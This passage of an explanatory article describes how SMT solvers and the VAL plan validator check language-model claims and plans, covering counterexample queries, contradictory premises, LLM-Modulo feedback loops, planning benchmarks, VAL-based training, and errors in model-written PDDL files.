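# SMT solvers and plan validators as independent checkers of language-model output

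## What SMT solvers and plan validators decide

An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical formulas about numbers, truth values and other kinds of data can all be true together. A plan validator simulates a sequence of actions and decides whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the sequence ends at the goal. Both predate large language models. Solvers were developed mainly in software verification, and validators in competitions between planning programs. People now use both to check the output of language models, because a model can present a false inference or an impossible plan as fluently as a correct one, and solvers and validators apply fixed rules however persuasive the prose is.

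SMT solvers and plan validators check a formal translation of the prose, often written by the model, and their verdicts apply only to that translation.

### What a solver takes in and what it returns

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its unknowns makes it true. The theories fix the meaning of symbols such as + and <, so the solver considers only choices that respect ordinary arithmetic, or whichever theory the user has picked. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) lists arithmetic, arrays, strings, finite sets and fixed-width machine numbers among the common theories. It also defines SMT-LIB, the input language of nearly all current solvers, including Microsoft's Z3 and the open-source cvc5.

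A user declares each unknown with its type, asserts some formulas and asks the solver whether they can all be true together. The *Overview* in cvc5's documentation starts with a puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. With a and b for their current ages, the assertions are a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a. The solver finds them satisfiable, with a = 18 and b = 14. A variant left as an exercise replaces 22 years with 20, which gives b = 13⅓. Because the script declares both ages as whole numbers, the assertions are then unsatisfiable. They would have a solution if the ages were declared as real numbers, and the puzzle's English wording leaves open which declaration is right.

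Solvers have three possible verdicts:

- **Satisfiable** (printed as "sat"): the solver has found a model, meaning a value for every unknown that makes all the assertions true. It can print the values, and anyone can substitute them back.
- **Unsatisfiable** ("unsat"): no such values exist. This is a much stronger statement, since it covers every candidate at once, often infinitely many. The solver can back it with an unsat core, which is a subset of the assertions that already conflict, and some solvers also print a proof.
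- **Unknown**: the search was inconclusive. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* gives two usual causes. The solver's method may be incomplete for that class of formulas, which can happen with statements about "every x", or the solver may have hit a limit on time or memory.

A solver may print values even after answering "unknown", but Barrett and colleagues require the values to satisfy the assertions only when the verdict is "sat". A pipeline that uses the values without checking the verdict could therefore pass on a solution that doesn't satisfy the assertions.

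### Testing a claim by looking for a counterexample

The interesting question about a chatbot's claim is usually whether it follows from premises such as a rule, a contract or the facts in the conversation. The premises P entail the claim C if C is true in every situation in which P is true. A counterexample is a situation in which P is true and C is false. The standard method is to have the solver look for one by asserting P ∧ ¬C, "P and not C". If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists and P entails C. If it returns "sat", the values it prints are a counterexample. *Propositional Logic*, a page of Microsoft's guide to Z3, makes the same point about a single formula, which is true under all values exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

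Take a refund rule. A delay of five hours or more earns a refund, a passenger's flight was six hours late, and a chatbot claims that a refund is due. Let d be the delay in hours and r the statement "a refund is due". In SMT-LIB, which puts the operator before its arguments and writes "if … then" as an arrow, the test looks like this:

```
(declare-const d Int)
(declare-const r Bool)
(assert (=> (>= d 5) r))   ; the rule
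(assert (= d 6))           ; the fact
(assert (not r))           ; the claim, negated
(check-sat)                ; verdict: unsat
```

The second assertion sets d to 6. Since 6 ≥ 5, the rule makes r true, but the last assertion makes r false. No values satisfy all three assertions, so the premises entail that a refund is due.

If the delay is four hours instead, the solver returns "sat", with d = 4 and r false, so the claim that a refund is due no longer follows. The claim that no refund is due doesn't follow either, because asserting r in place of ¬r also returns "sat", with d = 4 and r true. The rule as written covers delays of five hours or more and leaves shorter ones open. If the policy denies refunds for shorter delays, whoever writes the formalization has to notice that it needs a second formula, or an "if and only if" in the first one.

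A tempting error is to assert the claim itself and take "sat" for confirmation. That shows only that the claim is compatible with the premises. Running both queries separates four cases:

| P ∧ C | P ∧ ¬C | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | P entails C |
| unsat | sat | P rules C out |
| sat | sat | P leaves C open |
| unsat | unsat | P contradicts itself |

### Contradictory premises prove everything

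The last row of the table is the dangerous one. Suppose a second record gives the delay as three hours, so the script contains both d = 3 and d = 6. These premises are unsatisfiable before any claim is added. The queries for "a refund is due", "no refund is due" and "the delay was a hundred hours" therefore all return "unsat", which the method above counts as a proof. Any claim passes, because the solver looks for a situation in which the premises hold and the claim fails, and there is no situation in which these premises hold.

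Such a result is vacuous because the entailment is logically correct but provides no evidence for the claim. The contradiction may be less obvious than two conflicting numbers side by side. Barrett and colleagues point out that SMT-LIB accepts a recursive definition under which f(x) equals "not f(x)", and that this one line makes the whole set of formulas unsatisfiable, though the solver raises no error.

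The remedy is to check P alone before testing any claim, and to go on only if the verdict is "sat". The unsat core gives a second, partial test. In the example, the core could consist of just d = 6 and d = 3, and the absence of the negated claim would show that the premises conflict on their own. The presence of the negated claim would not show that the premises are consistent, because solvers do not guarantee a minimal core and can include the negated claim unnecessarily. Under the standard, the core lists only assertions that the user has labelled, so an unlabelled negated claim never appears there, even if it contributed to the conflict.

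### Planning problems and the validator's procedure

Checking a plan is a different sort of problem because actions change which facts are true. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for planning problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *PDDL* for a competition between planners, which are programs that search for plans. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain without advice on how to search.

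A planning problem consists of two files. The domain file defines the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. One domain file can serve any number of problems.

Fox and Long (2011) illustrate the format in *PDDL2.1* with a vehicle domain small enough to work through by hand. Its only action is driving. A vehicle can drive from one city to another if it is in the first city, the problem file lists that route for it, and its tank is not empty. Each drive lowers the tank by one level, from full to half or from half to empty. The truck starts in Rome with half a tank, and the car starts in Paris with a full one. The truck has routes from Rome to Paris, from Rome to Berlin and from Berlin to Paris. The car has routes from Paris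 to Berlin, from Berlin to Rome and from Rome to Madrid. The goal is to have the truck in Paris and the car in Rome.

The validator starts with the set s of facts that hold at the beginning and takes the plan one action at a time. It looks up the action's preconditions in s. If one is missing, the plan fails there. Otherwise it computes the next state,

s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts,

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. It repeats this to the end of the plan and then looks up the goal in the final state. Here is a three-step plan for the vehicles:

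| Action | Preconditions to look up | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drives Rome to Paris | truck in Rome, route exists, tank half, empty comes after half | truck in Rome, tank half | truck in Paris, tank empty |
| Car drives Paris to Berlin | car in Paris, route exists, tank full, half comes after full | car in Paris, tank full | car in Berlin, tank half |
| Car drives Berlin to Rome | car in Berlin, route exists, tank half, empty comes after half | car in Berlin, tank half | car in Rome, tank empty |

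Every precondition holds when its action is carried out, and the final state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. Fox and Long call a plan executable if all its actions can be carried out in order, and valid if it also reaches the goal. A plan that sends the truck to Paris through Berlin fails at the second drive because the tank is empty by then, although the route looks just as sensible on a map.

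VAL is the usual program for this job. According to King's College London's page on VAL, a user gives it the domain file, the problem file and one or more plans. It first checks that names and types match, then executes the plan as above. When a precondition fails, VAL can also print what would repair it. In the page's example, a plan has Bob reviewing a book that he owns but has not opened. The domain allows a review if the reviewer has the book open or if the book is not worth reading, so VAL prints advice to make one of these conditions true. The advice concerns only the state in the file, not whether Bob ought to open the book.

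"Valid" has a single clear meaning when actions happen one after another, but its meaning is less clear when plans involve durations and continuous change. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) notes that ambiguities in the definitions of planning languages have led to different interpretations of what a correct plan is. Validators also need a numerical tolerance. A plan may require an action at time √2, which no finite decimal expresses exactly, so a validator has to accept an approximation such as 1.41 or reject every plan that gives the time as a decimal. VAL's default tolerance is 0.01. VAL also has an option to assume that conditions too complex for it to verify hold, in which case the plan is valid only if they do.

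### Why checking a plan is cheaper than finding one

Validating the three-step plan takes twelve look-ups for preconditions, twelve changes to the set of facts and two look-ups for the goal. A plan with twice as many drives takes about twice the work. Fox and Long call validation tractable because the plan is finite and the validator only has to simulate it. Organisers of the 2002 planning competition needed an automatic validator to judge about 5,000 plans.

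Finding a plan means searching through possible sequences of actions. Each vehicle in the example can be in four cities with three fuel levels, which makes 12 conditions per vehicle and 144 for the pair. Ten vehicles have 12¹⁰ joint conditions, about 62 billion. Planners use shortcuts, but Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. Lecture slides from the University of Basel outline the proof, which turns a computer with bounded memory into a planning problem. Each of the machine's rules becomes an action at each memory cell, and the goal is the machine's accepting state. A plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast general method for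 planning would therefore settle P versus NP.

Validating a plan takes little computation relative to the plan's length, but that length can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a validator has to step through all of them.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with three strong conventional planners on 360 tasks. The planners had 30 minutes per task and each solved between 204 and 234 tasks, while Gemini solved 245. A language model does not guarantee that its plans work, but VAL checked every returned plan, including many with more than a hundred steps, so Gemini's successes could be counted without such a guarantee.

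An SMT solver's task is harder than a plan validator's because the solver must search for a counterexample or establish that none exists, whereas the validator only follows the plan it is given. This is why "unknown" is a normal verdict for solvers but has no counterpart in basic plan validation. Because a validator checks only the given plan, its rejection doesn't show whether another plan would work.

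### What happens to facts that nobody wrote down

Planners and SMT solvers treat missing information in opposite ways. In PDDL, a fact that the starting state does not list is false. Ghallab and colleagues made this the default in 1998. It is an instance of the closed-world assumption, which artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains as concluding that a statement is false when one cannot derive it. The original language had an option to turn this off, but Planning.wiki, a PDDL reference site, lists planner support for that option as poor or absent. SMT-LIB has an open world, so an unknown that no assertion constrains may take any value of its type, and the solver will use whichever value helps satisfy the formulas.

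Suppose that the author of the vehicle problem forgets the truck's route from Rome to Paris. The route is then false, and the validator rejects the correct plan. In fact no valid plan remains, since the detour through Berlin takes more fuel than the truck has. Routes back are easy to forget as well, because Fox and Long require an explicit entry for each direction. These omissions lead to wrong rejections, which somebody will probably notice. Leaving out an obstacle has the opposite effect. If driving required that the road not be closed, and the author forgot to list a closure, the road would count as open and a plan to use it would pass. (Numbers are an exception to the default. PDDL2.1 treats a quantity without a starting value as undefined, not as zero, and any comparison that involves it fails.)

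If the refund script omits the line d = 6, the delay is unconstrained. The solver can then choose d = 0 with r false, and the chatbot's correct claim fails the test. Leaving out a whole premise can remove entailments but not add any, because whatever follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them. Leaving out part of a premise, however, can add entailments. Suppose the written policy excludes delays caused by weather, but the formalization contains only d ≥ 5 → r. The missing exception makes the rule stronger than the policy, and the solver will prove that passengers stranded by a storm are owed a refund.

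The direction also reverses when the user wants a "sat" verdict, for example, when asking whether a timetable is possible. If the encoding omits a constraint, the solver can return a timetable that violates it.

### Three links, and the checker covers one

Every pipeline that checks a language model's output in this way has three steps. The formalization step translates ordinary language into formulas or PDDL. In the decision step, the solver or validator checks them and returns a verdict. The reporting step turns that verdict into something the user sees, such as a sentence, a green tick or a blocked answer. Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against company policies follow these steps, as do systems that check travel plans. Barring bugs in the checking program, only the decision step is guaranteed to be correct.

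In the refund case, the passenger types that the flight was six hours late, and a program turns this into d = 6. If the plane left six hours late but made up ninety minutes in the air, and the policy counts delay on arrival, the true value is 4.5 and the rule does not apply. The solver's proof is still valid for d = 6. Even when the formalization is faithful, the report to the user can be wrong, for example by presenting "not entailed" as "false", "unknown" as "no problems found", or a vacuous result as "verified".

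In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified formalization as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. The exact rate should not carry much weight, because it comes from a single benchmark and the survey gives most of its main findings its lowest certainty rating. The more important finding is that translations were often correct in form but wrong in meaning. A type check like VAL's catches a misspelt or undeclared name, but not a well-formed file about the wrong problem. Long before language models wrote plans, Fox and Long similarly remarked that a planner works with "models of the world and not the physical world itself".

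### Which claims fit

Four kinds of claim suit these tools well:

| Kind of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Three nights at $140 cost $420 | Negate the claim; "unsat" confirms it |
| Rule application | A six-hour delay earns a refund under this rule | Assert the rule, the facts and the negated claim; "unsat" confirms it if the premises alone are "sat" |
| Consistency | These five meetings fit into one day | Assert all the constraints; "sat" confirms it and supplies times |
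| Plan executability | These actions bring the truck to Paris | Run the validator on the domain, the problem and the plan |

None of the four covers whether a premise is true. A solver can work out what follows from a six-hour delay and detect that six hours conflicts with another record of three, but somebody has to look at the airport's data to find out how late the plane was.

Solvers also cannot decide vague or evaluative statements. "The delay was unreasonable" and "this is a generous policy" have no agreed truth conditions, so there is nothing definite to assert or negate. An author can supply a condition, for instance by defining an unreasonable delay as one of more than five hours. The solver will then decide whether the delay exceeded five hours, but its verdict does not refute a user who thinks four hours is unreasonable.

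## Checking a model's plan against a given planning problem

Checking is simplest when people have written both PDDL files and the language model supplies only the plan, because nobody has to check whether the model formalized the problem faithfully. The verdict can be wrong only if there is a mistake in the files, in the program that extracts the list of actions from the model's answer, or in the validator.

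### A four-step plan in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. A block is clear if nothing lies on it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand can lift only clear blocks, and it must be empty to do so.

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the domain file, a solved example and a new problem with four blocks. Block a stands on b, d stands on c, and the goal is to have c on a. A correct plan goes through VAL as follows:

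| Action | Preconditions, all present | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | a on b, d on c; b and c on the table; a and d clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack d from c | d on c, d clear, hand empty | a on b; b and c on the table; a and c clear; hand holding d |
| 2. Put down d | hand holding d | a on b; b, c and d on the table; a, c and d clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up c | c clear, c on the table, hand empty | a on b; b and d on the table; a and d clear; hand holding c |
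| 4. Stack c on a | a clear, hand holding c | c on a, a on b; b and d on the table; c and d clear; hand empty |

The last state contains "c on a", so the plan is valid.

GPT-4 answered with a different plan: unstack a from b, put down a, pick up c, stack c on a. The first two actions are possible and leave a, b and c on the table, d still on c, and the hand empty. Picking up c then requires that c is on the table, that the hand is empty and that c is clear. But d is on c, so c is not clear and the plan fails at step 3. GPT-4's plan takes apart the wrong stack, though it has the same four kinds of action in the same order as the correct plan and the solved example in the prompt.

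By default, VAL reports only that a plan failed. Its verbose mode also identifies the failed action and gives repair advice, which in this case is to make "c is clear" true. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, developed this advice for human planners in space operations. It gives the condition to achieve but not the actions that would achieve it, and they note that working out a repair can be as hard as planning.

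Valmeekam and colleagues converted VAL's output into English and sent it back to GPT-4. In their format, the message for the plan above would be that the plan is invalid because step 3, picking up c, has the unmet precondition that c is clear. If all the actions are possible but the plan misses the goal, the message lists the unmet goal conditions instead. Each message covers only the first action that fails. King's College London lists an option that makes VAL continue past a failed precondition, though the plan still counts as failed.

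An accurate error message may not be enough for a model to repair its plan. In one published exchange, the yellow block stood on red, red on orange and orange on blue, and the goal was to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4's fourth plan took the whole stack apart, put red on yellow and then tried to pick up yellow, which was no longer clear. The plan needed to put yellow on blue before putting red on yellow. The fifth plan failed on the same precondition, and the sixth repeated the first ten actions of the fourth.

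### The model proposes and the critic decides

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this exchange into a general design called LLM-Modulo, a name adapted from satisfiability modulo theories. The language model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. Hard critics check correctness, which VAL can do for PDDL problems. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, judge things like style or a user's preferences. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one fault, all the faults or a suggested alternative.

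People help write the domain model and clarify the problem, but they stay out of the loop. Someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be steering the model to the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

A critic is sound if it accepts only correct plans. Since nothing leaves the loop without the critic's acceptance, every plan that the system returns is correct relative to the PDDL files, however poor the model is. A program that typed random actions would enjoy the same guarantee. It would almost never return anything, though, because a critic can't accept a plan that nobody has proposed. The chance of finding a plan therefore depends on the model. If each proposal had an independent probability p of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in k rounds would be

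1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently had probability p of producing a valid plan, the chance of getting at least one in 15 rounds would be 79% for p = 0.1 and 14% for p = 0.01. Real attempts are not independent, because good feedback should raise p from round to round, and a model that repeats a rejected plan wastes a round.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model also acts as the hard critic. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own work, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

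The early results with VAL as the critic are now mainly of historical interest. Without feedback, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Of 50 people who each tried one of these problems, 39 found a valid plan. From each of three domains, Valmeekam and colleagues then took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed it up to 15 rounds of feedback. It solved 41 (82%) in Blocksworld, 35 (70%) in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and only 5 (10%) in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. Successful runs averaged between three and four rounds in the first two domains and seven in the third.

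These percentages refer to problems that GPT-4 had already failed once. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, its success rate over all problems would be about 88%. The experiment used only one kind of feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the content of VAL's messages and how much from extra attempts.

The renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but calls picking up "attack", unstacking "feast" and a clear block "province". One published failure is the four-block problem from the table above in this disguise. After six rejected plans GPT-4 answered that the goal was impossible, and it stuck to that answer until the rounds ran out, although a four-step plan exists. (The English prompt can't have helped. It describes one action as making the same fact both true and false.)

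A rejected plan can still shorten another planner's search. Valmeekam and colleagues also passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that repairs a starting plan step by step. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. This advantage disappeared when the problems used the misleading names.

### Models that plan as well as planners

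Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves at all, a stronger claim than that models benefit from critics. They held that what looks like planning is approximate retrieval of plans from training data. Corrêa and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with conventional planners on much harder problems, and their comparison bears directly on this claim.

The 360 tasks are new, which reduces the risk that models had seen them in training. There are 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and the largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. In a second run, random strings replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

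| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, specialist-built planners that each won a track of the 2023 competition. One of GPT-5's valid plans has 1,729 steps.

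The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, normal names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Best of the three planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 | 15 | 34 |
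| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini leads in four domains and trails in the other four. Someone who used the best planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini, on far cheaper hardware. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

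The best evidence for the thesis that language models can't plan was the effect of renaming. With problems posed in English and no solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems, but only one when the names were misleading. Changing the names of the actions should not affect a system that reasons from the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well by this test, since it lost only 14 of its 245 tasks.

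In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified the disguised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains from their structure alone, so it could still have retrieved what it had learned about them. It never identified the other four domains. If its performance depended mainly on recalling familiar domains, as the retrieval view holds, its losses should have been larger in the domains it did not recognise, but its net loss was seven tasks in each group.

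Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning, because it takes the same time to produce each token (a word or part of one) however hard the question is, while principled reasoning takes longer on harder questions. But the argument is about a single token, and newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that step-by-step prompts or training change the original prompt or training. That may be so, but the objection limits their thesis to models that answer without such reasoning.

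The thesis still has support for older models without reasoning training. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) deliberately tests such models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of their plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action.

Smaller open models may also have a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 questions to models with up to 27 billion parameters and looked for the smallest set of abilities that would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted best. One concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it changes. The other concerns the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a given fact can ever become true.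 With θ for a model's ability, b for a question's difficulty and σ for a function that turns the difference into a probability, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

The two factors multiply, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. A model with factors of 0.95 and 0.2 answers correctly only 19% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to handle single steps but hardly changed the other factor. Huang and colleagues didn't test frontier models, so their result doesn't conflict with Gemini's.

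The language models of 2023 generally couldn't plan, but the strongest models since then can. There is still no guarantee that any particular plan they produce is valid.

### What the validator is for when the model is good

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. VAL distinguishes these failures from valid plans, which matters more as plans get longer. If each step of a plan had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a 200-step plan would fail 18% of the time, and few people would read 200 steps closely enough to find the bad one. People also miss errors in short plans. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave 48 participants GPT-4's suggestions for a Blocksworld problem, three accepted an incorrect one, and two of those three submitted it as their own plan.

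When VAL rejects a plan, the user also knows to try something else, such as asking the model again or running a conventional planner. The domain scores suggest that this would help. In Rovers, for example, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. A user can run both and keep whichever plan VAL accepts.

A validator is even more useful when a model acts before it has a complete plan, because a mistake may then be irreversible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a simulated environment in which the model chooses one action at a time. After each choice, VAL checks the whole sequence of actions so far, and an impossible action ends the episode. The best set-up solved 40% of the solvable tasks this way, compared with 78% for the best set-up that wrote a complete plan first. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. The models could query the current state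 at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic barely changed the rate of impossible actions.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should intercept impossible actions, as in LLM-Modulo. In their environment, this would turn each fatal error into an error message. They leave open whether the models would then recover, and the exchanges with GPT-4 show that an accurate message doesn't guarantee recovery.

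### VAL as a training signal

VAL can also score a model's plans before anyone uses the model. It can check any number of plans without human graders, and it marks any valid plan as correct, even one that differs from the stored solution.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used it to train Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model. They generated 40,000 problems with solutions, 4,000 in each of ten competition domains. After three passes through the data with ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the stored plans, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains.

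For the version with VAL, they started with one supervised pass, which brought the model to 51.9%. The model then wrote three plans for each problem and VAL's verdict set the reward:

| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1.0 |
| All actions possible, goal missed | +0.1 |
| Unmet precondition | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

The training method compares the three plans and makes the better ones more likely. If all three fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from the problem, which is why training from scratch gave too weak a signal. Oddly, an answer that VAL can't read scores slightly better than a well-formed plan with an unmet precondition.

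The model trained with VAL's reward scored 78.1%, below the best supervised result. Its compact plan notation seems to have been a handicap, since supervised training with the same notation reached only 72.2%. Compared with that supervised model, it scored much higher on Blocksworld (92%, up from 4%) but much lower on Parking, a domain about rearranging cars (14%, down from 62%). Training with the reward doesn't require a planner to solve every training problem, but each pass through the data took about five times as long.

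None of this carried over to new domains. On 500 problems from two domains outside the training set, every version of the model scored 0%. The plans were mostly well formed and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the models had learned something general about which actions are possible, but not how to work toward an unfamiliar goal.

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, are more optimistic about transfer. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, first trains a model on correct and deliberately faulty plans with explanations. The model then writes out the state before and after every action, VAL checks each transition, and the result feeds into further training. At test time the model works without VAL. Each score below is a percentage of 100 test problems:

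| Model and training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B, VAL's verdict only | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Llama-3-8B, VAL's reasons as well | 94 | 64 | 79 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4, VAL's reasons as well | 91 | 59 | 78 |

Verdicts with reasons helped more than bare verdicts in every domain, most of all in Mystery Blocksworld. This is better evidence for the value of VAL's messages than the earlier feedback experiment, because it compares them with verdicts that give no reasons. The evidence for transfer is weaker. Verma and colleagues describe their test material as unseen domains and problems, but they report results for only three domains and give no separate score for a domain left out of training. Considered alongside the 0% that Belcamino and colleagues measured, the results from Verma and colleagues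 support the claim that planning improved in these three domains, but give little evidence that it improved elsewhere.

Plans from a model trained with VAL still need to be checked with VAL. The best Llama model got 6 of its 100 Blocksworld plans wrong, and only a check on each finished plan would reveal which. Verma and colleagues suggest putting the trained model into an LLM-Modulo loop, where it should need fewer rounds.

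### What a valid plan leaves open

GPT-4's failed plan for the four blocks becomes valid if the hand unstacks d from c and puts it down before step 3. VAL accepts the repaired plan even though it has six actions and four would be enough. Proving that a plan is the shortest possible requires ruling out every shorter one, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues needed an exhaustive search to find the minimum lengths for their tasks. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for valid plans, which can be longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often moves every block to the table and builds the goal from there, which is reliable but ignores any part of the stacks that was already right.

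The repaired plan also takes a off b, whereas the four-step plan leaves it there. VAL accepts this because the goal consists only of "c on a". Anyone who wants a to stay on b has to add that to the goal. Safety requirements also have to be stated explicitly. A hospital-bed domain by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues encodes which patients need isolation and which beds are dirty. A plan that breaks one of these rules fails, but a plan can still pass if it breaks a rule missing from the domain, such as a ban on moving patients at night.

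VAL can't confirm that a problem is unsolvable. When GPT-4 declared the renamed problem impossible, VAL treated the answer as an empty plan and reported the goal as unmet, which neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. Proving that no plan exists requires a planner that can exhaust the possibilities or produce a certificate for another program to check. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 episodes, and called a solvable task unsolvable in one of 1,440. In an LLM-Modulo loop, such a model would usually keep proposing plans for an impossible goal until the rounds ran out. The user would see the same result as for a solvable problem that was too hard for the model.

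## Checking a plan when the model also wrote the planning problem

Most people who need a plan don't have PDDL files, so they describe the situation in ordinary language, and a language model writes the problem file and sometimes the domain file. A planner then searches for a plan, and VAL checks the plan against those files. VAL's check is as strict as before, but a plan can now pass because the model wrote an easier problem than the user's.

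### One wrong line in the starting state

Suppose a user writes: "Blocks A and B are on the table, and C sits on A. Put A on B." Given the usual Blocksworld domain file, the model produces this problem file:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (arm-empty)
       (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear a)               ; wrong: C is on A
       (clear b) (clear c))    ; (on c a) is missing
(:goal (on a b))
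```

The user's problem takes four steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. For the generated file, a planner returns only the last two. The file contains every precondition for picking up A, including the false "A is clear", so VAL accepts that step. Stacking A on B is then possible, and the final state contains "A on B", so the plan is valid for the generated file. A robot that carries it out will lift A with C still on top.

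Neither the planner nor VAL can detect the mistake, because both start from the same list of facts and neither receives the user's sentence. VAL's check is therefore independent of the planner's search but not of the model's translation.

This file contains a clue, since C is not on the table, on another block or in the hand. The domain file doesn't require every block to be somewhere, but a small extra program could enforce that rule. If the model had also written `(on-table c)`, the clue would be gone, and the file would describe an ordinary arrangement of three blocks that differs from the user's.

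The false line "A is clear" does more harm than the missing line "C on A", because a planner exposes mistakes that make a problem impossible but not mistakes that make it easier. If the model had left out "C on A" without adding "A is clear", no action could clear A. The planner would find no plan, as with the truck's missing route from Rome to Paris, and someone would then check the file.

An automatic repair can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one. Adding one line, either "C on A" or "A is clear", would make the unsolvable file solvable, but the first is correct and the second produces the file above. The repair loop in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for small edits and stops as soon as the file is executable, so it would stop after either addition.

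### How to tell whether two planning problems are the same

Measuring how often models make such mistakes requires a correct file for comparison. It also requires a way to compare files that differ in wording but not in meaning. Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, count two problems with the same actions as equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f turns one into the other. With s₁ and s₂ for the starting states, and G₁ and G₂ for the sets of states that satisfy each goal, this means

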